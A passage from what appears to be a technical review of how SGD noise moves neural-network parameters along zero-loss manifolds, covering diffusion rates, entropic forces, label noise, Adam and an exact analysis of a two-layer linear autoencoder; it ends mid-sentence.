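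How long a very weak spring goes unnoticed depends on its relaxation time. If the parameters start at a solution and receive independent kicks of standard deviation s at each update, the variance of their displacement after t updates is approximately

s²(1 − e^(−2ηλt)) / (2ηλ).

While t is much shorter than the relaxation time 1/(ηλ), the variance is close to s²t for any λ. Once t is much longer than the relaxation time, the variance settles at s²/(2ηλ). For λ = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.01, the relaxation time is 10⁸ updates. The table gives the typical displacement (the square root of the variance) for s = 0.001 along three straight directions.

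| Updates | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 100 million | 10 | 6.6 | 0.005 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 7.1 | 0.005 |

After a million updates, the weak spring has reduced the displacement by half a percent, which no realistic experiment would detect. For a training run of that length the difference between the two eigenvalues has no practical importance. It does matter for claims about what happens in the long run. (The last rows also assume that the curvature stays the same over distances of 7 or more, which is unlikely in a real network.)

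### Recognising diffusion in data

The usual test for distinguishing diffusion from bounded fluctuation is to plot the mean squared displacement against the number of updates, t. The displacement measure grows in proportion to t for diffusion, levels off for fluctuation, and grows as v²t² for steady directed motion at speed v. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with slopes 1, 0 and 2. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, call the slope the diffusion exponent. Values below 1 indicate subdiffusion and values above 1 indicate superdiffusion.

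Diffusion can hide directed motion. With a diffusion coefficient D and directed motion of v per update, the mean squared displacement along the manifold is 2Dt + v²t², and the second term overtakes the first only after 2D/v² updates. If the angle on the synaptic-noise ring also advanced by a millionth of a radian per update, the two terms would become equal after a million updates. A shorter experiment would show mostly a random walk. Averaging the displacement itself over many runs from the same starting point can help reveal the directed motion, because the undirected steps cancel. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used more than 10,000 such runs and estimated D as half the slope of the mean squared angular displacement.

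Fluctuation can also hide diffusion if one measures total distance in parameter space. In the version of the ring with sampling noise, radial fluctuation contributes about 0.00005 to the squared distance between the parameters at two widely separated times. Movement around the ring takes two million updates to contribute as much. Someone who stopped after 100,000 updates would see a plateau and might conclude that the parameters were not diffusing. Projecting the motion onto the tangent direction avoids this problem, provided one knows the manifold well enough.

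An exponent between 0 and 2 can have several explanations. Kunin and colleagues show that it exceeds 1 when successive updates tend to point the same way, and that it can fall below 1 when they tend to reverse. Summing the motion of many springs of different stiffness can also give an exponent below 1 over a wide range of times, because stiff springs level off earlier than soft ones.

The exponent may also depend on when the measurement starts. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found superdiffusion early in training and subdiffusion later. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) measured the mean squared displacement of a network's weights from several starting times and found that the curves differed during part of training, an effect physicists call ageing. One should therefore check that curves from different starting times agree before fitting a single D.

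On a manifold of finite size, even free diffusion eventually levels off. The angle on the ring keeps spreading without limit if we count full turns, but the parameters can never be more than 2 units from where they started. Diffusion along the ring gives a mean squared straight-line distance from the start of 2(1 − e^(−Dt)), which begins as 2Dt and approaches 2. With synaptic noise, it is within 1% of that limit after ten million updates. The position then has a stationary distribution, which is uniform around the ring. Comparing losses can distinguish this plateau from that of a weak spring, because the loss is equal all around the ring, whereas a spring raises it with distance from the spring's centre.

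Measurements of neural activity often have the same limit, because an activity pattern of constant strength moves on a sphere. Pashakhanloo therefore tracks the average similarity between a stimulus's current activity pattern and its earlier one, and estimates the diffusion rate from the slope of the similarity's decay. On the ring, this similarity is the average cosine of the angle travelled, e^(−Dt). With synaptic noise, it falls to 0.61 after a million updates and to 0.37 after two million.

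### The conditions behind the theory

The derivations assume a learning rate small enough that ηλ is well below 1 in the steepest direction and the fluctuations stay within a region where the manifold is nearly straight and the curvature nearly constant. None of the formulas for bounded fluctuation apply at the point (10, 0.1) of the two-weight network, where the average update overshoots. Huang and Deng add that the standard continuous equation neglects momentum (the common practice of carrying over part of the previous update) and breaks down for large batches. Momentum is easy to include when the errors are independent. If each update keeps a fraction β of the previous one, every error eventually moves the parameters 1/(1 − β) times as far, so the usual β = 0.9 multiplies the D of the η² law by 100.

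The data must also come from a fixed distribution, because otherwise the manifold itself moves. Pure diffusion can begin only late in training, after any directed motion along the manifold has ended. *The Geometry of Grokking* describes an earlier phase, in which weight decay pushes the parameters along the zero-loss set towards smaller weights. Noise can have a similar effect. *Learning the identity* (2026) reports that SGD with noisy targets slides along the hyperbola ab = 1 until a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

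Many practical training runs violate the assumption of independent errors, which is natural in online learning, because they shuffle a finite training set and use each example once per pass, or *epoch*. As long as the parameters barely change during an epoch, its errors add up to zero, so the rest of the epoch undoes every kick along a flat direction. For a quadratic loss with M batches per epoch and no momentum, Kühn and Rosenow calculated that the variance in flat directions is η²M⟨e²⟩/6, however small the eigenvalue λ. This replaces the usual formula when λ is below 3/(ηM). For kicks of 0.001 and 1,000 batches per epoch, the typical displacement stays at about 0.013, whereas independent kicks of that size would move the parameters a distance of 1 in a million updates.

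This cancellation is exact only if the errors do not depend on the parameters. It should be much weaker for diffusion under the η³ law when an epoch is longer than the relaxation time, because each example's push along the manifold is multiplied by a different normal displacement each time the example recurs. A finite training set can therefore suppress the diffusion that is usually faster while leaving much of the slower diffusion.

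The diffusion coefficient D is also meaningful only if the gradient errors have finite variance. Huang and Deng report that researchers still disagree about whether gradient noise has heavy tails, which would make very large errors far more common than in a normal distribution. If the tails were heavy enough to make the variance infinite, occasional long jumps would dominate the motion, and the mean squared displacement would no longer give a reliable value for D.

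## Theory and tests of noise that favours some solutions over others

Solutions with the same loss can respond differently to noise. The formulas for pure diffusion assumed that the valley around the manifold has the same width everywhere, but the curvature across the valley more than doubles between (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) on the hyperbola ab = 1. Such differences can push the parameters steadily along the manifold even though the average gradient on it is zero, which is the main objection to treating the motion as a random walk.

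### How a change in curvature creates a force

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains the push with a straight valley whose loss is g(y)x²/2. The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y, and g(y) is the curvature across the valley at y. A particle slides downhill in this valley under noise of temperature T, which adds variance 2T per unit time in each direction. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

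The slope of the loss along y is g′(y)x²/2. It is zero on the floor, but noise keeps the particle off the floor, and x² is positive on both sides, so the pushes from the two sides add up instead of cancelling. If x settles much faster than y moves, we can hold y fixed and average over x. The variance of x is then T/g(y), and the average force on y is

−g′(y)⟨x²⟩/2 = −(T/2) g′(y)/g(y).

This force tends to move the particle down an effective potential (T/2) ln g(y), towards wider parts of the valley. (Di Carlo and colleagues give the potential as T ln g(y), which omits the factor of 1/2 in the loss but doesn't change the direction of the force.) Physicists call such a force entropic because it comes from how much room the fluctuations have and disappears without noise. Di Carlo and colleagues also measured a force of this kind in image classifiers.

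The force is fairly weak. In the long run, the probability of finding the particle near y is proportional to 1/√g(y), so a fourfold increase in curvature only halves it. The temperature cancels out, so stronger noise brings the particle to this distribution sooner but does not change the distribution. In the two-weight network with synaptic noise and a very small learning rate, the weights spend as much time in the long run with a between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. The force slows their spread along the hyperbola but cannot keep them near (1, 1).

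### The general equation

Li and colleagues treat curved manifolds and noise of any covariance Σ, provided that the rank of the Hessian H is the same all along the manifold. Their method is to track the solution that the parameters would reach if the noise stopped and they followed the gradient downhill in infinitely small steps. The strong pull towards the manifold does not change this endpoint, so it drops out of the calculation and only the slow motion remains. Using a theorem that Katzenberger published in 1991, they proved that the parameters after t/η² updates approach, as η goes to zero, a random process Y(t) that stays on the manifold:

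dY = Σ_T^(1/2) dB − ½ H⁺ ∇³L[Σ_T] dt − P ∇³L[H⁺Σ_NT] dt − ½ P ∇³L[V] dt.

Here Σ_T is the covariance of the tangent noise, Σ_NT is the covariance between normal and tangent noise, and P projects onto the tangent directions. H⁺ is the inverse of H in the normal directions and zero in the tangent ones. V is the covariance of the normal fluctuations divided by η, so its entries are the ⟨eₖeₗ⟩/(λₖ + λₗ) derived earlier. The i-th entry of the vector ∇³L[M] is the sum over j and k of ∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ times Mⱼₖ. This vector measures how the average gradient changes when the parameters fluctuate with covariance M.

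The tangent noise Σ_T^(1/2) dB produces the random walk whose diffusion coefficient grows as η². The term with H⁺ ∇³L[Σ_T] keeps this walk on the manifold, as the inward pull does after a sideways step on the ring of minima. This term depends on the manifold's shape but not on how the loss rises around it.

The term with Σ_NT matters when kicks off the manifold and kicks along it are correlated. Suppose outward kicks on the ring tend to come with anticlockwise ones, and inward kicks with clockwise ones. A sideways kick of a given length turns the point through a smaller angle when the point lands further out, so the clockwise turns are slightly larger on average. With kicks of 0.001 and a correlation of one half, the point drifts clockwise by 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per update. Over a million updates, this drift adds up to half a radian, while diffusion moves the point by about one radian.

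The term with V is the general form of the force in the straight valley. For noise that is equally strong in all directions, it pushes the parameters down the slope of ¼ ln(product of the positive eigenvalues), in agreement with the calculation above. (The corollary that Li and colleagues print for this case has ½ in place of ¼, but their theorem gives ¼.)

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) points out that SGD does not always minimise a hidden quantity along the manifold. The push on the parameters follows the change in H while treating V as fixed, although V also varies from point to point. The push therefore need not be the gradient of any function, and could in principle keep the parameters circulating.

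### Label noise and the trace of the Hessian

Label noise gives a much simpler equation. In a regression with one output that the network can fit exactly, redrawn label errors of variance δ² produce gradient noise with covariance δ²H. This has no tangent part, so the first three terms vanish. V equals δ²/2 in every normal direction, which leaves

dY = −(δ²/4) ∇_T tr H dt,

where ∇_T is the gradient along the manifold and tr H, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Nothing random remains in this limit. The parameters slide steadily towards solutions with a smaller trace and cover a fixed distance in about 1/η² updates.

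Blanc and colleagues found this effect in 2020, but their proof covers only about η^(−1.6) updates, in which the parameters move about η^0.4, a distance that shrinks to zero as η does. In 2021, Damian and colleagues combined many such stretches to prove that SGD with label noise finds a nearly stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. Li and colleagues were the first to describe the whole path.

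In the two-weight network the slide follows from a line of algebra. The gradient for a single example is r(b, a), with r = (abx − y)x, so an update turns a into a − ηrb and b into b − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

new a² − b² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

The cross terms cancel, and the imbalance a² − b² shrinks whatever the sign of r. On the hyperbola, r² averages δ², so the imbalance falls by a factor of e every 1/(η²δ²) updates, as the general equation predicts. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1, weights that start at (2, 0.5) reach about (1.38, 0.72) after 10,000 updates and (1.006, 0.994) after 50,000. Once a equals b, no example can unbalance the weights, so label noise causes no diffusion along this curve.

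Without noise and with infinitely small steps, a² − b² would never change. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) show that a large class of symmetries has a conserved quantity of this kind, and that gradient noise changes it systematically. Each such symmetry direction has one balance point, which does not depend on where training started, unless the noise vanishes, as it does when a network fits all its data exactly. For two layers that rescale against each other, the balance point is where the gradient noise is equally strong in both.

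The balance point can lie at infinity. Some networks normalise a layer's activity, so multiplying all the layer's weights by a constant does not change the output. The gradient is then at right angles to the weight vector, and every finite step makes the vector longer. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that noise makes the weights grow without limit unless weight decay prevents it.

Directed motion can also change a network's predictions on new data. Li and colleagues studied a linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². It has far more coefficients than examples, so many solutions fit the training data exactly, but most of them predict badly. For inputs of +1 and −1, the trace is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ², whose smallest value for given coefficients is the sum of their absolute values. Label noise therefore leads to the exact fit with the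 smallest sum of absolute coefficients. If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, this fit recovers them from on the order of κ ln d examples, whereas gradient descent from large initial weights needs on the order of d.

### Where diffusion remains

The η³ form of diffusion needs about 1/η³ updates to cover a fixed distance, which is 100 times as many as the slide needs when η = 0.01. The parameters therefore slide before they diffuse, and they can diffuse freely only among solutions where the slide has stopped.

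If the slide ends at an isolated point, the same force pulls the parameters back when they move away from it. Suppose the force removes a fraction cη² of a displacement at each update, and the diffusion coefficient is kη³. The variance then settles at kη³/(cη²) = (k/c)η, so it stays bounded and is proportional to the learning rate. The noise acts like a weak spring of stiffness cη in a direction where the Hessian provides no stiffness.

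Label noise exerts no force along flat directions that come from rotation symmetries. Rotating the hidden units of a two-layer linear network rotates the whole parameter vector without changing its length, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays the same. The trace is therefore constant along these directions, and the parameters only diffuse. The network that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied has no other flat directions, so a theory of pure diffusion can hold for it even though it fails for the hyperbola.

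With other kinds of noise, constant curvature alone does not prevent directed motion, as the ring with correlated kicks shows. The ring's symmetry only ensures that the speed of this motion is the same everywhere. For the speed to be zero, the noise must also have no bias towards clockwise or anticlockwise.

With synaptic noise, or any other noise that has a component tangent to the solution manifold, the parameters drift and diffuse along the manifold at the same time. When the noise enters through the gradient, both motions take about 1/η² updates.

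### Sixteen dimensions of the identity

*Learning the identity* tests these ideas in a network whose only task is to copy its input. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, and each matrix is the identity plus a matrix of trainable weights. Setting all trainable weights to zero solves the task, but so does any other choice of weights that gives W₂W₁ = I. Training uses fresh examples whose targets are the inputs plus random noise.

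Gradient descent with a finite step size η follows the slope of L + (η/4)|∇L|² more closely than the slope of the loss L. Applying this correction to each batch and averaging gives the *entropic loss*, which is L plus η/4 times the expected squared norm of the batch gradient. Since L is constant on the solution manifold, the second term alone should determine which solutions SGD favours.

With one input and one output, the solutions form the hyperbola ab = 1. The study uses the squared error without the factor of 1/2, so for noise of variance 1 the expected squared gradient is 4(a² + a⁻²). This is 17 at a = 2 and 8 at a = 1, and gradient noise is smallest at the balanced solutions, where the runs ended. With the factor of 1/2, the values would be 4.25 and 2, equal to the traces of the Hessian at those two points.

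With 16 inputs and outputs, each direction can have its own noise variance λ. If W₁ stretches a direction by a factor s, W₂ has to shrink it by the same factor, and the gradient noise is proportional to s² + λ/s². This is smallest at s = λ^(1/4), so the singular values of W₁ (its stretching factors) should be the fourth roots of the noise variances. For example, a variance of 1/16 gives a factor of 1/2. Rotating the hidden units doesn't change the gradient noise, so minimising the noise determines 136 of the 256 flat dimensions and leaves the 120 dimensions of rotation undetermined.

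SGD followed the fourth-root law closely in five runs with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 16. In a further test of nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with ten runs each, the average error in W₁ᵀW₁ (which contains the stretching but not the rotation) was between 0.5% and 4.8%. The solution with all trainable weights at zero would have had an error of 58.5%. For noise that is equal in all directions, the law predicts that W₁ is a pure rotation or reflection. After two million updates, W₁ was close to a rotation or reflection in each of 16 runs, but to a different one each time.

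Weight decay changes this outcome. It penalises the trainable weights but not the identity added to them, so among rotations the penalty is smallest at W₁ = I. Under equal noise, weight decay brought W₁ close to the identity, at least in runs that started near enough to it. Under unequal noise, it pulled each singular value from the fourth root towards 1, as predicted, but no finite amount of weight decay should make it exactly 1.

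For deeper networks, the theory predicts that only the first and last layers depend on the noise variances, while each layer in between stretches all directions equally. Experiments with three, four and five layers matched this prediction. The three-layer test used six runs of 1.5 million updates.

How the weights enter the network also matters. When each trainable matrix was a product of two matrices, SGD drove these products almost to zero without any weight decay. All the gradients vanish when both factors are zero, so noise and diffusion stop there. After 800,000 updates under equal noise, the trainable branches contributed about 0.2% of the size of the input, compared with 91% when the matrices were trained directly. In networks with ReLU units, the figures were 0.3% and 87%.

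The study does not prove that SGD converges to the predicted solutions. The learned W₁ᵀW₁ departs from the prediction when the inputs also have unequal variances and the input and noise covariances have different principal directions (so the two matrices do not commute). In two dimensions, this gap persisted at smaller learning rates and widened as the variances became more unequal. All the experiments used small models, fresh data, a constant learning rate and no momentum.

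The mismatch may mean that the entropic loss is too simple. It assigns a value to every solution, whereas the force in the general equation need not be the slope of any function. With synaptic noise, the gradient noise is the same at every solution, so the entropic loss predicts no preference among them, yet averaging over the fluctuations gives a push towards lower curvature. The fourth-root law is well supported within its setting, but the rule behind it is probably not general.

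### Noise that selects sharper solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that label noise can lead SGD to sharp solutions, although many accounts hold that noise leads to flat minima, where the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small. They solved for the minima of the entropic loss in a linear network of any depth and found that all of them have the same Hessian eigenvalues. If the label noise is equally strong and independent in all outputs, these minima are also the flattest solutions. Otherwise they are generally sharper than the flattest solutions, and they can be arbitrarily sharp.

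In the identity task, for example, with two outputs whose noise variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the favoured solution has a trace of about 11.2 (for the loss with the factor of 1/2), whereas the flattest solution has a trace of 8. Most of the difference comes from the output with less noise. Because its variance is small, enlarging that direction in W₂ to compensate for shrinking it in W₁ adds little to the entropic loss, but it raises the curvature. If one output has no noise, the entropic loss has no minimum at finite weights. In the experiments of *Learning the identity*, the corresponding singular value of W₁ kept shrinking in this case, and that of W₂ kept growing.

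This is consistent with the theorem about the trace, because label noise gives a gradient covariance proportional to H only if the errors are equally strong and independent in all outputs. With unequal errors, the trace is no longer the quantity that falls. Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, and the solutions became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. The sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, so the noise was causing it. Huang and Deng likewise warn against treating SGD's preference for flat solutions as universal.

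A flat final solution is also weak evidence for motion along a manifold, because SGD can select flat regions before it settles into any valley. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, saved copies at various times and continued training the copies without noise. Later copies ended in flatter valleys, until a point after which they all ended in similar solutions. Yang and colleagues interpret this as SGD hopping between separate valleys until the hopping freezes. Stronger noise delayed the freezing and led to flatter endpoints.

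### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu derived the corresponding equation of motion and showed that, with label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of H, rather than the trace, which is the sum of the entries themselves.

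In the two-weight network this sum is |a| + |b|, which is smallest at the same balanced solutions as before. On the ring of minima, however, the trace is 2 everywhere, so label noise under SGD favours no angle θ. The sum of square roots is √2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which falls from 2 on the diagonals to 1.41 on the axes. Adam should therefore move the parameters towards the axes, where one of them is zero. A rotation that leaves every eigenvalue unchanged can still change the diagonal entries of H, so results about free diffusion under SGD do not necessarily hold for Adam.

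Adam's preference helps in the sparse regression described above. Li, Wen and Lyu used 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, and found that Adam's test error dropped abruptly at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined gradually as they added data. In a second task, the networks had to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD, but a higher trace and a higher test error.

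The theory assumes that Adam averages squared gradients over a period proportional to 1/η², about as long as the slide along the manifold takes. It does not include weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, the variant that does.

### Large steps without noise

A large learning rate can also keep the parameters off the manifold, even without noise. When the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, gradient descent on the full data overshoots and oscillates across the valley. In the two-weight network, r = ab − 1 then keeps changing sign, but r² stays positive, so a² − b² shrinks by the same formula as under label noise.

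In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) proved a general result of this kind for least-squares problems that the model can fit exactly. Near the flattest solutions, gradient descent lowers the largest eigenvalue as it moves along the manifold, at a speed proportional to the square of the oscillation. The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the smallest value of the largest eigenvalue on the nearby manifold.

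- If η is below 2/λ*, the oscillation eventually dies out and the parameters converge to a solution that is usually not the flattest.
- If η equals 2/λ*, they approach one of the flattest solutions slowly, with a distance proportional to 1/√t after t updates.
- If η is slightly above 2/λ*, they end up jumping back and forth across one of the flattest solutions forever.

For the hyperbola, λ* is 2, so the critical learning rate is 1. With η = 0.5, any solution with a² + b² above 4 is unstable. Gradient descent that starts near (2, 0.5), where a² + b² is 4.25, oscillates until a² + b² falls below 4, then stops well short of (1, 1). With label noise, the weights would have continued to (1, 1).

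The flattest solutions need not be isolated. Suppose the product of two 2 × 2 matrices must equal a fixed target whose singular values differ. This problem has eight parameters and a four-dimensional solution manifold, and MacDonald and Vidal show that the flattest solutions form a two-dimensional surface within that manifold. Large steps favour this surface over other solutions, but they do not favour any particular point on it. The theorems apply only close to such a surface, so they do not explain how a network gets there from a typical starting point.

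## Exact results for a two-layer linear network trained by SGD

Rotational symmetry allows pure diffusion in the network that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov trained to reproduce its input. The network has n inputs, p hidden units (with p at least n) and n outputs. For an input x, the hidden activity is Ux, the output is WUx, and the loss is

½|x − WUx|² + (γ/2) × (sum of all squared weights),

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Each update uses one new example from a fixed distribution. The network is a crude model of smell: the inputs stand for odours, the hidden layer for the piriform cortex (a brain area that processes smells) and the output for what the animal perceives. The main simulations used n = 10, p = 20, γ = 0.04 and a learning rate of η = 0.005, and most of the numerical examples below use the same values.

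### The solution manifold

Weight decay keeps the network from copying its input exactly. Suppose the input has mean square s along one of its principal axes (perpendicular directions in which its components are uncorrelated), and a unit input along this axis evokes a hidden pattern of squared length ω. If the second layer is the mirror image of the first, the output is ω times the input. The reconstruction error then lengthens the pattern in proportion to (1 − ω)s, and weight decay shortens it in proportion to γ. The two effects balance at ω = 1 − γ/s. For all axes together, the solutions are

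WWᵀ = I − γΣ⁻¹ and U = Wᵀ,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. If s is 1 on every axis, the output is 96% of the input. The formula requires s to be greater than γ on every axis, because otherwise weight decay shrinks the pattern to nothing.

The relation U = Wᵀ has a short proof. Setting the average gradient to zero gives CUᵀ = γW and WᵀC = γU, where C = (I − WU)Σ. The first equation implies that C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Transposing that equation and subtracting the other one gives (U − Wᵀ)(C + γI) = 0. Since C + γI is invertible, U must equal Wᵀ. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) contains this theorem for networks that reproduce their input, and Pashakhanloo and Koulakov showed that the proof still works when the hidden layer is wider than the input.

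The average gradient also vanishes at points where the network ignores some of the axes. The Hessian there has the negative eigenvalue γ − s for each ignored axis, so these points are saddles and SGD eventually leaves them. All stable solutions therefore compute the same map from input to output. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves a similar uniqueness result for products of any number of matrices with weight decay, for almost every target.

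The hidden-layer patterns for all inputs of length 1 form an ellipsoid that has the same shape at every solution and differs only in orientation. The fixed shape depends on weight decay. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all solutions of two-layer linear networks without weight decay and shows that the hidden patterns can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the weights solve the task while the hidden patterns form the outline of an elephant. But if the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, the hidden patterns are fixed up to rotations and reflections, so the similarity between any two of them is the same at every solution. The solutions of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network approach this case as γ goes to zero.

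### Counting the eigenvalues

A tangent direction changes W by

T = WWᵀΩW + KW⊥

and U by the transpose of T. Here Ω is any antisymmetric n × n matrix (Ωᵀ = −Ω) and K is any n × (p − n) matrix. The rows of W⊥ span the hidden dimensions that no pattern uses. To first order, this changes WWᵀ by TWᵀ + WTᵀ. The Ω terms cancel because of their opposite signs, and the K terms vanish because WW⊥ᵀ is zero.

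The Ω term rotates the hidden patterns among themselves, with one independent rotation for each pair of input axes, or 45 for ten inputs. The K term tilts any of the ten patterns towards any of the ten unused dimensions, which adds another 100. The total of 145 agrees with the formula np − n(n + 1)/2.

The network has 2np = 400 parameters, so 255 eigenvalues must be positive. When Σ is the identity matrix, they take only three values:

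| Direction | Number | Eigenvalue | Value at γ = 0.04 | Sampling noise at a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of hidden patterns among themselves | 45 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Rotation towards unused hidden dimensions | 100 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Weight change that keeps WU fixed to first order but raises the loss | 155 | 2γ | 0.08 | none |
| Symmetric change of WU | 55 | 2(1 − γ) | 1.92 | present |
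| Antisymmetric change of WU | 45 | 2 | 2 | none |

(Pashakhanloo and Koulakov print 2 − γ in place of the last eigenvalue in their section on Gaussian inputs, but their general formula gives 2.)

Without weight decay, the solutions are all pairs of matrices with WU = I. This condition imposes 100 independent equations on 400 parameters and leaves 300 flat dimensions. Weight decay keeps 145 of them flat and gives the other 155 the eigenvalue 2γ.

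The two-weight network shows where this value comes from. With weight decay and an average squared input of 1, one of its two solutions is a = b = √(1 − γ). Moving a small distance t along (1, −1) raises the penalty by γt²/2 and lowers the product ab by t²/2. The product already falls short of its target by γ, so the larger shortfall raises the squared-error part of the loss by about another γt²/2. The total increase is about γt², which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2γ.

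The restoring force in these 155 directions is weak. Each update removes 0.04% of a displacement, so the relaxation time is 2,500 updates, compared with about 100 for a symmetric change of WU. In an experiment of a few hundred updates, the 155 directions would look almost as flat as the 145 true zero modes.

Deeper linear networks have a similar spectrum. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly constructs the zero modes of linear networks from inter-layer transformations that leave the network's function unchanged. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) adds a penalty of strength β on the weights. Rotations between neighbouring layers still have eigenvalue zero, while the symmetries that the penalty breaks have eigenvalue 4β. Neither value depends on the details of the task.

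### How examples rotate the hidden patterns

At a solution with Σ = I, an SGD step on example x changes the first layer by −ηγWᵀ(I − xxᵀ). The xxᵀ term lengthens the hidden pattern for x, because the output for x is slightly too small. The I term is weight decay, which shortens all hidden patterns. Since I − xxᵀ is symmetric, the update can stretch or squeeze the arrangement of hidden patterns but cannot rotate it, which would need an antisymmetric matrix. This agrees with the general symmetry argument, which rules out any tangent component in an example's gradient at a solution.

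Now suppose that earlier examples have left the hidden patterns slightly deformed, so that U is Wᵀ(I + E) and the second layer is (I + E)W, with a small symmetric matrix E. From the gradient that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derive for such points, the tangent part of the next update is proportional to

ηγ(xxᵀE − Exxᵀ).

This difference is antisymmetric, so it produces a rotation. It vanishes if x lies along one of the axes of the deformation E, and generally not otherwise. Geometrically, the rotation arises because two successive stretches along oblique axes combine into a stretch plus a small rotation.

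(The symmetry argument still applies at the deformed point. But there the gradient is perpendicular to rotations of the deformed network, which differ slightly in direction from the tangents at the nearest solution.)

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and its hidden patterns are too long by a fraction ε along the first axis. A training example (x₁, x₂) then turns the patterns by ηγεx₁x₂/2 radians. A typical ε at the standard settings is 0.002, so (1, 1) turns them by 2 × 10⁻⁷ radians. The input (1, −1) turns them equally far the other way, and (1, 0) does not turn them at all. Flipping the sign of one component of a Gaussian input gives an equally likely input, so turns in either direction are equally likely and add up to a random walk.

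To leading order, the rotation is rigid, so it preserves the length of every hidden pattern and the angle between any two. The second layer turns together with the first, so the output does not change. A decoder fitted to the hidden patterns at one time would gradually fail, but the similarities between patterns would fluctuate only slightly.

SGD cannot rotate the patterns into unused hidden dimensions. Each update adds combinations of the columns of U and the rows of W to those same columns and rows. At a solution, both sets span the same ten-dimensional space, so an update of any size starting there keeps them within it. Sampling noise therefore moves the network along only 45 of the 145 flat dimensions.

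### The speed of diffusion

When the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, each of the 55 symmetric changes of WU fluctuates with variance ηγ². The factor γ² appears because the error that drives the fluctuation is γx. The mean squared rotation per unit of squared deformation contributes η² and another γ², which gives the η³ law and a fourth power of γ. Adding up the contributions of all deformations, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that two perpendicular hidden patterns rotate towards or away from each other's original positions with diffusion coefficient η³γ⁴(n + 2)/(16(1 − γ)). A pattern can turn towards n − 1 others, so its total diffusion coefficient is

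D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)).

At the standard settings, η³ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, γ⁴ is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, (n − 1)(n + 2) is 108 and the denominator is 15.36, so D is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹² squared radians per update. The average cosine between a hidden pattern and its starting position decays as e^(−Dt), so it takes about 4.4 × 10¹¹ updates to fall to 0.37.

At a thousand updates per second, this would take 14 years. An animal that learned from one stimulus per second would need about 14,000 years. Doubling both η and γ, however, makes diffusion about 130 times faster. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used η = γ = 0.1 in a three-input demonstration. With those values and purely Gaussian inputs, the formula gives a decay time of 14 million updates.

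At fixed η, D grows roughly as n², but a network with more inputs does not necessarily drift faster. A single example's gradient grows with the squared length of x, which is n on average, so η has to shrink as n increases or the updates will overshoot. If ηn stays fixed, D falls roughly as 1/n.

The small value of D also means that a little synaptic noise would hide the effect of sampling noise. Suppose every weight receives an independent random change with standard deviation σ at each update. Projecting this noise onto the tangent directions gives a diffusion coefficient of σ²(2p − n − 1)/(8(1 − γ)) for each hidden pattern. This equals the D from sampling noise when σ is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is a few millionths of a typical weight. Sampling noise alone can cause drift, but in this network and at these settings it would be the main cause only if the weights were otherwise almost perfectly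 stable.

The direction of the motion could distinguish sampling noise from noise in the weights. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov point out that noise of equal strength in all weights would cause diffusion in every direction of the tangent space. With 20 hidden units, about two thirds of this diffusion would move the patterns into previously unused hidden dimensions, where sampling noise never moves them.

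### Comparison with simulations

The results for the solution manifold and the eigenvalues are exact, but the formula for D keeps only the leading term for small learning rates and small fluctuations. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov therefore tested it by training more than 10,000 copies of the network from one point on the manifold, each on a different random sequence of examples. They discarded an initial phase, in which the fluctuations build up, and then followed the hidden patterns for several test stimuli.

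Averaging over many copies is necessary because diffusion initially changes a pattern's direction much less than fluctuations do. At the standard settings, fluctuations change the direction by about 0.004 radians. They contribute about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the mean squared angular displacement, while a million updates of diffusion add only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The fluctuations' contribution soon stops growing, so the slope of the mean squared displacement then measures diffusion.

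The simulations agreed closely with the theory for both the diffusion coefficients and the fluctuations in pattern length. The theory predicts a variance of

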